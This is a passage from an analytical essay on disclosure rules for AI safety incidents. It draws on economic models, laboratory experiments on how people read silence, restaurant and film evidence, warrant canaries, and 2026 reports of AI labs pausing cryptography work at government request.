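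Polinsky and Shavell argue that firms have a stronger incentive to test under voluntary disclosure because they can hide a bad result and suffer if they have no result to show. In their fuller model, a duty to disclose reduces testing but doesn't end it, because firms can still use the results to adjust their prices. They conclude that either rule can be better for society, since a duty makes firms reveal more of what they know but also leads them to learn less. The difference between the rules disappears if firms must compensate customers for all harm, because customers then have no reason to care about the risk.

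Less testing isn't always bad. Shavell found that sellers spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. However, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds that a duty no longer gives the best outcome when owners know more than buyers before they investigate. AI developers are surely in that position, because they often have some idea which tests their models would fail.

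Tougher enforcement can make the problem worse. The Nottingham School of Economics summarises a model by Dahm, González and Porteiro in which an agency spends money on detecting withheld information and fines the firms it catches. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also discourages firms from looking for information. A year without reports could then mean that the law has deterred developers from monitoring.

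Requiring testing as well as disclosure would not fully solve the problem, because regulators know too little to perfectly control what firms find out. Polinsky and Shavell agree that a duty to disclose would clearly be desirable if regulators had that control. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but needn't test whether the smoke is toxic. A developer could likewise run every test on an official list and skip an unlisted one it expects to fail.

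A legal duty to disclose works only if the state can sometimes establish what a firm knew, and keeping logs of tests and alerts makes that easier. Logs raise the chance of detection in the concealment inequality and help an inspector distinguish a developer that hid an incident from one that never noticed it. But a duty to keep records must be paired with a duty to test, because otherwise a developer could run no tests and hand over records that are complete but empty.

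### From omission to false statement

The nil return described in the first section requires a signed statement for each period, even when there is nothing to report. This changes the offence from failing to report to signing a false statement, because someone who wants to conceal something can no longer do so by staying silent.

That raises both the chance of detection, q, and the penalty, F. Suppose the law adds a $2 million penalty for a false statement to the $1 million penalty for failing to report. Suppose the chance of detection also rises from 10% to 20%, because investigators know whom to question and the signer can't claim to have forgotten. The expected penalty then rises from $100,000 to $600,000, so a developer would now report an incident that costs $300,000 to disclose. The signer may also face personal penalties while getting little of what the company saves by concealment,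 and so could refuse to sign even when lying would save the company money.

Anyone concealing an incident could also leave the form blank. If that brings a $50,000 late fee and an inquiry with a 30% chance of uncovering the incident, the expected cost is $350,000. This is cheaper than lying, so it becomes the effective threshold. If nobody follows up on blank forms, the threshold falls most of the way back to its original level, however large the penalty for lying.

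The statement also helps companies with nothing to report, because the threat of punishment makes their denials more believable. Polinsky and Shavell note that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath, so it can find out what a firm knows when a private auditor can't.

The statement can also deal with deliberate ignorance if it requires the developer to say that it ran specified monitors throughout the period and found no incidents. A developer that switched its monitoring off could not truthfully say this, although it could truthfully say "We know of no incidents."

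### Warnings that inform rivals

An AI developer's rivals also read its safety reports. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, uses the episode to introduce a model of what a competitor learns from such a warning. Ding notes that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans.

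In the model, a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a danger can warn the public, which lets defenders protect themselves. The warning proves only that the danger exists. But advanced laboratories find dangers more often, so a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. This hurts an advanced laboratory most, because it could lose its lead.

In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find a danger, and 70% of the laboratories that find one are advanced. Only 18% of these advanced laboratories issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The rival knows this, so it infers from a warning that the laboratory has a 60% chance of being advanced, and it speeds up after 61% of warnings. Silence lowers the public's estimate of the chance of a danger only slightly, from 20% to 16.5%.

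In this model, paying laboratories to issue warnings can make accidents more likely than if nobody could warn at all. When the reward is large enough, a third of the advanced laboratories and half of the others issue warnings, and the rival speeds up after every one. Without outside rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk, because a laboratory that cares about accidents won't issue a warning that does more harm than good.

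Adding a confidential channel works much better, even though it reaches fewer defenders. Some advanced laboratories switch to it, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and more laboratories report overall.

Ding points out that the rival would learn more from reports if the law required them, because advanced laboratories could no longer hold theirs back. The rival would see a 70% chance that a reporting laboratory is advanced and would always speed up. Under Ding's accident formula, a duty to publish every finding would raise the chance of an accident from 3.6% to 3.8%, while a duty to report every finding through the confidential channel would lower it to 3.2%.

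This complicates the first section's suggestion that an authority could publish the fact of filing and keep the contents secret. In this model, a rival would learn as much from an announcement that a named developer has reported a danger as from a public warning. A safer design would require every developer to file a return each period, even with no danger to report, and the authority would publish only whether each return had arrived. Outsiders could then see who had failed to file, but rivals couldn't tell which returns reported a danger.

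Ding's percentages come from chosen inputs and are not estimates for real companies. The model has one rival and assumes it can still catch the leader. If the lead were too large to close, news of progress would discourage the rival. Real warnings may also reveal progress directly, as Anthropic's did by including benchmark results.

### Dockets and review dates

Silence means something different once an authority holds a confidential report, and outsiders can learn from it if they know enough about the procedure. *Reputation and Disclosure in Dynamic Networks* (Buhai, 2025) models a sealed file listed on a public docket. The public also knows who holds the file and when each review takes place. At each review, the holder keeps the file, passes it to the next office or releases it.

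Outsiders know the holder's leanings, so each time it keeps the file, they can rule out the contents that would have led it to act, without reading the file. In one of Buhai's examples, the contents follow a bell curve around what the public expects. The first holder keeps the file only if its contents lie within 0.6 standard deviations of that expectation, so one decision to keep it rules out 55% of the possibilities. The holder later passes the file on, which rules out contents within 0.2 standard deviations, because it would have kept those. Only 29% of the original possibilities remain, in two bands on either side of the public's expectation.

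Without the docket, outsiders learn much less from the same delay, because they can't tell whether anyone has reviewed the file or which office has it. Buhai also shows that if a report must pass through two offices with opposite biases, and outsiders can't see which one stopped it, the offices won't pass on every report.

Reviews also limit how long a holder can wait. Each time it keeps the file, its reputation suffers, while the benefit of delay shrinks as the contents go out of date. If that benefit starts at four times the harm to its reputation and halves every year, the holder will release the file at the first review after two years. This holds only if reviews continue and the holder cares about its reputation, which an official who expects to leave before the next review may not.

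The exact calculations also hold only for a single file whose review dates are unrelated to its contents. If an office reviewed alarming files sooner, the timing would reveal something about their contents. The docket entry could also alert rivals in the way Ding describes. A docket helps only with non-publication, because a company that conceals an incident never gives the authority a file to list.

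## Whether people read silence correctly

The models in the last two sections assume that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. Economists have tested this assumption in real markets and in laboratories, where they can control what everyone knows. In the laboratory, people mostly think too well of whoever stays silent, unless they quickly find out the truth.

### A game with one secret

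At a Harvard laboratory, Jin and colleagues had 324 people, most of them undergraduates, play a game much like the earlier example of five safety scores. In each of 45 rounds, a computer paired the players anonymously and showed one of them, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 5. The sender could report the number or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number to the nearest half. Receivers earned 110 points for an exact guess and less the further off they were. Senders did better the higher the guess, losing 29 points if it was 1 and gaining 110 if it was 5. Everyone knew the rules, including that a blank message meant the sender had chosen silence.

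In theory, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 after silence.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
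| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| True average after silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Unraveling began as predicted but stopped at senders with a 2. Without feedback, receivers guessed about 2.25 when senders stayed silent, so a sender with a 2 did better by hiding it.

The average number that senders withheld was well above 1, so a receiver who always assumed the worst would also have been wrong, though not by much. In an earlier run at New York University, where the best guess after silence was 1.5, Jin and colleagues calculated that a receiver who guessed 1 would lose about 2 points on average. One who guessed 3, the average of all the numbers, would lose about 26. Assuming the worst was therefore much safer in this game than ignoring the silence.

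After the 45 rounds, the researchers asked receivers how often senders had reported each number. Receivers knew that senders rarely reported a 1. But those without feedback thought senders had reported about 27% of their 2s, when the true figure was about 42%. They therefore overestimated how often silence meant a 2 and underestimated how often it meant a 1.

Even though they played both roles, many people who shrewdly hid low numbers as senders still guessed naively as receivers. Higher stakes made little difference. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten for one last decision, receivers fell 9.3% short of the best payoff they could have expected, compared with 10.5% before.

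Feedback made receivers' guesses more accurate. In one group, the computer revealed the true number after every round, and the average guess after silence fell from 2.19 in the first fifteen rounds to 1.50 in the last fifteen, when the true average was 1.46. Receivers in the other two groups were still guessing about half a point too high at the end. But the feedback group may have learned to guess lower without learning why. They thought senders had reported 32% of their 2s, when the true figure was 50%. If so, they might have to start again in a different game.

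The researchers showed some players how often senders had reported each number over the whole session. Among those who had received no other feedback, this barely changed the average guess after silence, which went from 2.13 to 2.17. The first version of the paper, in 2015, found that these statistics did improve guesses. Because the evidence is mixed, an authority shouldn't count on teaching the public to interpret silence by publishing disclosure rates.

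Montero Muñoz and Sheth (2019) let participants consult each other and, separately, gave the game a more realistic context, but receivers' guesses about hidden information hardly changed. They partly blame senders, because those with middling numbers would have gained by disclosing more often. Similarly, Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that unraveling was still incomplete when Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2015) replaced the receiver with a computer, which couldn't be naive. Better readers would therefore lead senders to disclose more, but not everything.

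### Partial and complicated reports

AI developers often publish some test results and leave out others. Farina and Leccese studied this partial silence with 120 students, who received no feedback. In half of the experiment, each sender had one secret number, as before. In the other half, each sender had two and could report both, one or neither.

Senders with two numbers were more open, reporting 51% of their 2s, compared with 29% among senders with one number. They expected receivers who saw one number next to a gap to become suspicious, but receivers did not. Receivers guessed 2.6 on average for the missing number, when the true average was 1.83. In the version with one number, they guessed 2.25 when the true average was 1.79, so a partial report seems, if anything, to have made them more trusting.

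These senders disclosed more because they wrongly expected silence to arouse suspicion, and without feedback they couldn't discover their mistake. But a company can watch how customers and investors react to its omissions, and it may omit more if nobody reacts.

Related experiments suggest that many people don't think about what is missing. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) had people invest after seeing a selected set of other investors' outcomes, and many failed to account for the selection. The mistake was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated. That is a bad sign for AI disclosure, because the companies choosing what to publish know far more than most of their readers.

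If a law forbids silence, a company might still bury bad news in a long report. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, tested this with 294 people and secret numbers from 1 to 10. Senders had to report the secret number truthfully, but could present it as a sum of up to twenty positive and negative numbers, which the receiver had 60 seconds to add up. Senders with a 1 or a 2 used at least fifteen numbers more than 72% of the time, while those with a 9 or a 10 used five or fewer just as often.

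Senders benefited from making their reports complicated. When they split the true total into at least fifteen numbers, it averaged 3.7 and receivers guessed 4.2. Receivers knew why senders made reports complicated. Had they ignored the sum and relied only on their stated beliefs about which senders used long sums, they would have guessed about 2.5. But many trusted their arithmetic too much. In a separate test of four such sums, 73% thought they had got at least three right, and 64% had. Receivers learned the true number after every round, and their mistakes shrank but didn't disappear.

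The version published in 2022 is less definite about the cause. Receivers may be overconfident, or they may be naive about why senders choose complexity. Either way, requiring a company to publish a safety report doesn't guarantee that readers will find the bad news in it. The company would find it harder to hide an incident in a one-line nil return.

### Films, salad dressing and restaurants

Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before its release, a practice called a cold opening. If filmgoers interpreted this correctly, they would expect a bad film and stay away. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films. Cold openings were associated with 10% to 30% more domestic box office revenue, and the fans who went tended to be disappointed. In a companion paper published the next year, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo noted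 that films without early reviews were worse than average.

Another possible explanation is that studios withhold films whose fans ignore critics. Those films could have earned as much with reviews. An earlier draft of the study, with 856 films, offers some evidence against this. It reported a 15% gain at the American box office but none abroad or in DVD sales. Reviews are available by the time a DVD goes on sale, but fans who ignore critics should have bought the DVDs anyway. The published version, however, presents the result only as a correlation and includes a warning that selection may play a role.

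Studios opened only 7% of the films in the draft's sample cold, which is odd if the practice was so profitable. The draft suggests that studios overestimated how sophisticated filmgoers were, so they may have disclosed for the same reason as the senders with two numbers.

Mathios (2000) compared supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Under the voluntary system, low-fat dressings all carried labels and most fattier ones didn't. The unlabelled dressings varied considerably in fat, so unraveling was incomplete. Once every bottle had a label, the fattiest dressings lost sales.

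The fall in sales is better evidence that missing labels kept useful information from shoppers than that shoppers had been too trusting of unlabelled bottles. Even shoppers who correctly judged the average fat content of unlabelled dressings couldn't have told which bottle was the worst, and would have bought less of it once they could. To show that shoppers misread silence, one would need to know whether the previously unlabelled dressings lost sales as a group, and to rule out a general shift in taste towards low-fat food.

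Los Angeles began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene grades at the door in 1998. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2005) cites Jin and Leslie's (2003) finding that hygiene, as measured by inspectors, then improved. If diners had already been punishing restaurants that didn't show their results, the new rule should have made little difference. However, inspectors may have become more generous once they knew the grades would be posted. Diners also can't blame a restaurant for not showing a grade unless it has a convenient, credible one to show.

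### When the best stay silent

Silence can also come from firms with nothing to hide. Bederson and colleagues studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to disclose their hygiene grades. Only 58% of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, as unraveling would suggest. But among restaurants with an A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that barely earned the grade.

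Business schools show a similar pattern. Luca and Smith (2015) found that mid-ranked schools were the most likely to disclose their rankings and top schools the least likely, as Bond and Zeng report in *Silence is Safest* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An applicant who took silence as a sign of a poor school would have badly misjudged the best ones, but few would have done so because they had already heard of those schools.

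Harbaugh and To explain how such prior knowledge can lead people to withhold good news. In their example, adapted here to AI, developers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every developer above 1/3 earns a safety certificate. Outsiders also form their own impression of each developer, and the chance that it is favourable equals the developer's quality. If nobody mentions certificates, outsiders estimate a developer's quality at 2/3 after a favourable impression and 1/3 after an unfavourable one.

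A developer that barely earned the certificate can then expect an average rating of 4/9:

1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9

The best developer can expect 2/3. The weakest certificate holder therefore has the most to gain by mentioning its certificate, and outsiders may assume that any developer that does so is the weakest, with a quality of 1/3. That is less than the 4/9 it can expect by staying silent, so even the weakest holder keeps quiet. Outsiders then can't tell from silence who has a certificate. But the same model has another equilibrium in which every certificate holder mentions it.

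To test the idea, Harbaugh and To checked how often economists at California's public universities called themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course outlines. Those in departments with doctoral programmes, where almost everyone has a PhD, used the titles significantly less often. That fits the theory, although the departments may just differ in how formal they are.

Bond and Zeng offer a different explanation for cases where firms don't know what their audience wants. An extreme result might please one reader and alarm another, so a firm that dislikes risk may prefer silence, which gets a middling reaction from both. Firms with moderate results disclose, and readers correctly conclude that a silent firm is at one extreme or the other. The high score for finding software flaws, mentioned earlier, could put a developer in this position.

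An AI developer could use either explanation as an excuse for silence. The modesty argument is weaker for incidents, because it works only if outsiders have some other way to judge quality, as when diners have eaten at the restaurant or applicants know the school's name. Outsiders know roughly which developers build the most capable models but much less about which have had incidents, so a developer with a clean record has good reason to say so.

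Harbaugh and To suggest making disclosure compulsory or having a third party publish the news, so that nobody looks too eager. They also favour tougher standards and finer scales. If most developers can pass a safety test, the best may not bother to mention passing, but they would have more reason to publish a result that few others could match.

### Regulators, journalists and investors

None of these experiments tested regulators, journalists or safety researchers. Those professionals know more about AI than students do, but the students' mistake didn't come from ignorance of the subject. They knew everything about the game except how to interpret a blank, and learning the truth soon afterwards helped them.

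The feedback group needed few examples to learn. Its 90 members saw 675 silent messages over the whole session, or about seven or eight each. Someone following a single AI developer that reports once a year would need seven years to see as many, even if the truth always came out. A regulator that oversees ten developers could see ten cases in a year, provided it checks on the silent ones. If it investigates only the reports it receives, it never learns what the silent developers withheld. Occasional audits of developers that reported nothing would therefore help the regulator learn to interpret silence, as well as deter concealment.

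Journalists find out what a company was hiding when a scandal breaks, but they seldom get confirmation that a silent company had nothing to report. This skewed feedback could make them too suspicious of silence, which is the opposite of the students' mistake.

There is some evidence that audiences get better at reading silence with experience. In auction experiments by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), buyers bid against each other for items whose quality the seller could hide. Farina and Leccese note that the players' departures from the theory tended to disappear as they learned. They also cite Bourveau, Breuer and Stoumbos (2020), who found that learning increased disclosure in the streetcar industry of the 1890s.

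Competition between developers may help even if readers never get better at interpreting silence. In an experiment by Sheth (2021), receivers faced two senders and chose which one to deal with. According to Farina and Leccese, adding a second sender significantly reduced concealment, although receivers grew no more sceptical of hidden numbers. Senders disclosed because they expected receivers to choose whoever was open. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to buy from those that withhold test results, without working out what a missing result means.

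Investors have a reason to ignore a company's silence even when they understand it. Qu, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, studied a game in which players gain by matching what others do, much as a trader gains by anticipating the market. Skilled players were less likely to analyse a disclosure when they had this incentive, especially if they thought the others wouldn't understand it. An investor who expects other investors to ignore a missing safety report likewise has little to gain by studying the omission. A regulator doesn't have this incentive, so it is more likely to use its skill to analyse the omission.

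Misreading silence also leads to larger errors when silence is more informative. In the earlier example, some developers had no test result and the rest could publish theirs for free. Suppose readers ignore silence and value every silent developer at the overall average of 0.5. Developers then publish results above 0.5 and withhold the rest. If half of all developers have no result, the silent ones average 0.42, so readers overestimate them by 0.08. If just 1% have no result, the silent ones average about 0.25, and the error is three times as large.

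Rules that remove the innocent reasons for silence therefore help careful readers most, and leave careless ones further from the truth. Many people consider only the information in front of them, so the authority should reduce this problem by showing in its register that a report is missing. If a developer misses a deadline, its entry could read "report overdue".

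## Warrant canaries: what happened when companies signalled by stopping

A warrant canary is a regularly renewed statement that a company has received no secret order from the government. When an order arrives, the company stops renewing the statement and hopes its users will notice and infer that it has received one. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners took underground because the birds fell ill from carbon monoxide before people did.

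Most canaries concern national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand customer records from phone companies, internet providers and banks without a judge's approval. The letters often come with a gag order that forbids the company from revealing what the FBI wanted, or even that the letter exists. Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, notes that the FBI issued more than 15,000 letters about US citizens and residents in 2012. By 2008, the public knew of only three court challenges to such letters.

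### From a dated statement to an inference

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital rights group, explained the method in a 2014 guide. With dates added, its example works like this:

1. In January, an internet provider reports that it received no national security letters between July and December.
2. It promises to publish a new report every six months.
3. In March, the FBI serves it with a letter and a gag order.
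4. In July, the provider publishes its next report and leaves out the sentence about letters.
5. Readers compare the two reports and infer that a letter arrived between January and June.

Readers need a date to tell whether a canary still holds, and a schedule to tell whether a renewal has been missed. Some companies also sign their canaries cryptographically, or include the day's weather and headlines to show that nobody wrote them in advance.

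EFF advised companies to leave at least a few months between the end of each period and the report on it, so that a company with a new order has time to go to court. But with half-yearly reports and a three-month gap, readers would not learn of an order served in early January until the end of September.

A canary looks much like a nil return, but the company volunteers it, and no regulator chases a missing one.

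### Silence and lies in court

A gag order can make a company keep quiet, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, and canaries rely on that limit. EFF cites a ruling that New Hampshire couldn't force its citizens to display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their number plates. Courts have sometimes upheld compulsory statements, such as health warnings on cigarette packets, but they have tended to require that the statements at least be true. EFF knew of no court that had upheld compelled false speech.

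Wexler argues that judges should apply strict scrutiny to any order to keep a false canary going. The government would then have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored way of serving it. The government already lets some companies report their orders in bands of 250, so it could let a company with a canary do the same instead of forcing it to lie. The government might answer that switching from zero to a band would reveal the first order, which it wants to hide.

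In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2016) called canaries a "high-school trick" that wouldn't fool a judge. Some readers of the post argued that a company that sets up a canary has arranged a code in advance, so dropping the statement breaks the gag order just as announcing the letter would. Others doubted that a company could be required to keep saying it had never received one. One reader added that the government could hardly prosecute a company over a missing canary without confirming that the letter existed.

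Courts have settled very little about warrant canaries. In 2014, EFF could not cite a ruling that upheld one, and it advised companies to ask a court for protection before dropping a canary.

Whether the government can compel a company to publish a false statement matters more for interpreting renewed canaries than missing ones. Suppose that one company in five has received a secret order and that no company forgets a renewal. If the government can't compel false renewals, a renewed canary means there was no order. If it can compel them from half of the companies with orders, 10% of all companies publish false renewals and 80% publish true ones. A renewed canary then leaves an 11% chance of a secret order, while a missing one still means that an order has arrived.

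### Apple, Reddit and SpiderOak

Apple used to state that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law behind the government's bulk collection of phone records. It stopped publishing the statement on 18 September 2014, and observers guessed that an order had arrived. According to Wexler, this was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the format of Apple's reports. Wexler still thought the uproar showed that a dropped canary can get a message across, although the message in this case was probably wrong.

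Reddit said in its transparency report for 2014 that it had received no national security letters. Its report for 2015 described other legal orders but didn't mention national security letters, and news of the omission spread on 31 March 2016. Schneier concluded that Reddit had received such a letter. A commenter pointed out that Reddit hadn't deleted anything, because the earlier report was still there and covered only 2014. To accuse Reddit of breaking a gag order, the government would have had to argue that Reddit should have put a false sentence in the new report.

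Schneier then asked, "now what?", and couldn't think of anything useful to do with the news. A letter can affect a single user or millions, and outsiders couldn't tell how many this one affected, whether Reddit was fighting it, or how long the secrecy would last. Moving to a site without a canary wouldn't have helped, since that site could have received a letter without anyone noticing.

Some of Schneier's readers suggested more detailed canaries, such as separate statements that no letter had covered more than one user, or that the company had received no more than ten letters. These would give users a better idea of their risk. But the more detail a canary gives, the more it reveals of what the gag order protects, and the harder it is to defend as mere silence.

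In 2013 Ladar Levison, the owner of the email service Lavabit, sent a stronger signal by shutting it down, which meant users didn't have to decide whether to leave. He had received secret orders for customer records, and wrote in a farewell message that Congress had passed laws against speaking freely "in situations like this". Journalists soon inferred that a secret demand had led to the closure, but they couldn't tell which legal power the government had used.

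False alarms are hard to correct because a company with something to hide can offer the same explanation as an honest one. The canary of SpiderOak, a backup company, disappeared in August 2018, and the company then said the canary had only changed. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, replied that changing a canary has the same effect as removing it. He wrote that either SpiderOak had received a letter and now had to pretend otherwise, or it had misunderstood its own canary, and that "no one knows" which.

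### Why Canary Watch closed

In 2015, the Calyx Institute's *Our new project* introduced Canary Watch, a website that tracked canaries. Its backers included EFF and groups at Harvard and New York University. The list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 in about a year.

When Canary Watch closed in 2016, EFF reported that companies often renewed their canaries days or weeks late, or never. Some canaries moved to a new web address without warning. Others vanished, sometimes along with the whole website, and later came back unchanged. The wording sometimes changed slightly, and nobody could tell whether that meant anything. Canary Watch couldn't easily automate its checks because some companies renewed daily and others once a year, in formats that ranged from plain text to images. These problems caused many false alarms, as forgotten nil returns did in the first section's example.

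The coalition gave happier reasons for closing. It said that it had met its goals and that the fast spread of the Reddit news suggested internet users could do the monitoring themselves. EFF also said that nobody had received a court order or a government request to shut the project down, which was necessary to say because the group had spent a year teaching people to be suspicious of disappearances.

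EFF acknowledged that readers couldn't know for certain whether a changed canary was a real signal. Public attention doesn't solve that problem, because outsiders can count missing renewals but a company under a gag order can't confirm what any of them means.

Better administration would remove some of the confusion. Wexler mentions proposals for a service that would regularly prompt companies to renew their canaries, so that fewer forget, and for a standard tag that web browsers could read, which would make gaps easier to spot. Users would still not know what to do when they spotted a gap.

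### Bands that start at zero

The government offers companies another way to report secret orders. In January 2014 it agreed that they could publish the number of national security letters they had received over six months in bands of 1,000, starting with 0–999. They could instead combine the letters with other national security orders and use bands of 250, starting with 0–249. In EFF's example, a company with 654 letters reports 0–999, which is also what a company with one letter would report.

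AT&T reported receiving 2,000–2,999 national security letters in the first half of 2013, which revealed that it had received some. Only the lowest band can hide whether a company has received any orders, and only if companies with no orders also report that band. EFF argued that a company with no orders doesn't have to use the government's formula, so a company that reports 0–249 has almost certainly received at least one.

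Suppose that 20 out of 100 companies have received orders and all 20 report the lowest band. If the other 80 report zero, unraveling happens again, because readers can tell that every company in the band has received an order. If half of the 80 also use the band, perhaps because their lawyers are cautious, only a third of the companies in the band have received an order. If all 80 use it, the share is 20%, the same as before readers saw the reports.

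Pinterest's reports show how switching to a range can suggest that a company has received a national security request. From July 2013, its quarterly reports included the line "National Security: 0". In 2015 it switched to half-yearly reports and gave the figure as 0–249. EFF thought the change strongly implied that Pinterest had received a request, since otherwise it would have kept reporting zero.

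An AI regulator that published incident counts in bands could avoid this guessing by giving zero its own band. It could still group higher numbers to protect details of the incidents, but readers would know which companies had reported none.

Twitter sued the government on 7 October 2014 for the right to publish more exact figures about the orders it received. It also sought the right to publish a canary, so Wexler saw the suit as a first step towards a ruling on whether the government can compel a company to lie. The case never produced that ruling. In March 2023, in *Twitter v. Garland*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided that the government could stop Twitter from publishing the exact figures. After reading classified evidence, the judges found that the restriction satisfied strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

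The decision concerned true figures that the government wanted to keep secret, so it is still unclear whether the government could force a company to falsely report a count of zero. But companies that rely on strict scrutiny to protect their canaries should be less confident than they were in 2014.

### Former OpenAI employees

Private agreements can silence people too. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing employees agree never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then told former employees that it was releasing them from these agreements, except where an agreement bound both sides.

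Outsiders still couldn't tell which former employees were free to speak. Some therefore proposed a kind of canary, in which everyone who had always been free to speak, or had since been released, would say so publicly. Anyone who stayed silent would then stand out.

Critics objected that the legal theory behind warrant canaries doesn't carry over to private contracts. The First Amendment restrains the government, but a contract can require people to speak because they agreed to it. A company could conceivably use one to require former employees to say, falsely, that they were free to criticise it. A court might refuse to enforce such a clause as grossly unfair or against public policy, but nobody should count on that. OpenAI seems very unlikely to sue someone merely for failing to volunteer a lie, since people stay silent for many reasons, but future agreements could be written with these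 canaries in mind.

In reply, supporters said that the proposal relies on people who can speak to make the silence of the others more noticeable, and doesn't require anyone to make a statement in advance and then withdraw it. How well this works depends on how many of the people who are free to speak do so. Suppose that half of a group of former employees are still bound and say nothing. If 80% of the rest declare that they are free, there is an 83% chance that a silent person is bound. If only 30% do, the chance is 59%, not much better than a guess. Many people who are free to speak would have reasons not to, such as shares in the company or friends who still work there.

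### The pause in cryptography research

In 2026, the US government began making secret requests of AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The two sides had talked privately since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

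VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them did. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who said all three had paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency. Google's work had come to a near standstill in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

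Outsiders had little chance of noticing that a result was late, because AI companies don't publish a timetable of their research. At the end of November, Anthropic even published papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Anyone judging by its publications would have thought its cryptography research was going well.

The Information reported on 30 November that OpenAI had paused possible cryptography breakthroughs, and on 3 December the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. Two days later the companies issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had promptly told the government. They said they had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when", and would not publish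 their methods or exact discovery dates. They did not mention a pause or a request for one.

The companies argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A company that had received no request could have written the same sentence, although a suspicious reader might have taken it as a hint, as journalists did with Levison's farewell message.

A canary could have revealed the request earlier. Suppose Anthropic had promised, at the start of 2026, to publish a statement in the first week of every month that no government agency had asked it to stop or limit its research the month before. If the request reached Anthropic in October, as the reported pause suggests, the early November statement would have been missing, at least three weeks before the first press report.

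Outsiders would have learned only that some agency had asked for something. They wouldn't have known whether the request concerned encryption, biological weapons or an unreleased model, whether Anthropic had agreed to it, or whether and how to protect themselves.

Events in December suggest how people would have filled that gap. The NSA warned on 2 December that some cryptography was weaker than people had believed, but neither it nor the companies named the affected standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that some people then feared that RSA and elliptic curve encryption, two widely used methods, no longer worked, or that banks were days or weeks away from being vulnerable. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have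 always existed'*, quotes an official at Britain's cyber security agency who confirmed that the discovery was valid but said it posed no immediate threat. A missing canary in November would have invited similar guesses, with no official explanation to limit them.

The NSA's warning had gaps, but it included advice, which a canary could not have given. The NSA told organisations to move to newer encryption, and both companies brought forward their own moves to the first half of 2027.

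A canary limited to requests about cryptography would have been more useful to the public, but also to spies. If Anthropic had dropped it, spies would have learned which company had found something important and roughly when. The companies have since chosen to withhold that date. In Ding's model, safety warnings alert rivals in the same way.

A canary also works only if the company wants to send the signal. The First Amendment argument helps a company silenced against its will by a gag order, but the press reports describe a request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". A company that agrees with the government about secrecy has little reason to publish a canary. If customers demanded one, the company could word it to cover only formal legal orders, and then truthfully renew it every month while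 complying with informal requests.

According to Geo News, the NSA is considering a rule that would require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and another that would give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would become binding requirements. Courts have left open since 2014 whether a company may signal a secret by dropping a statement. AI companies would face that question if the rules became binding and came with a legal duty to conceal the NSA's involvement.

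### Models held back for unpublished reasons

The government's requests to limit new models have sometimes been public. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that officials wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was limiting the release at the administration's request, according to an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026).

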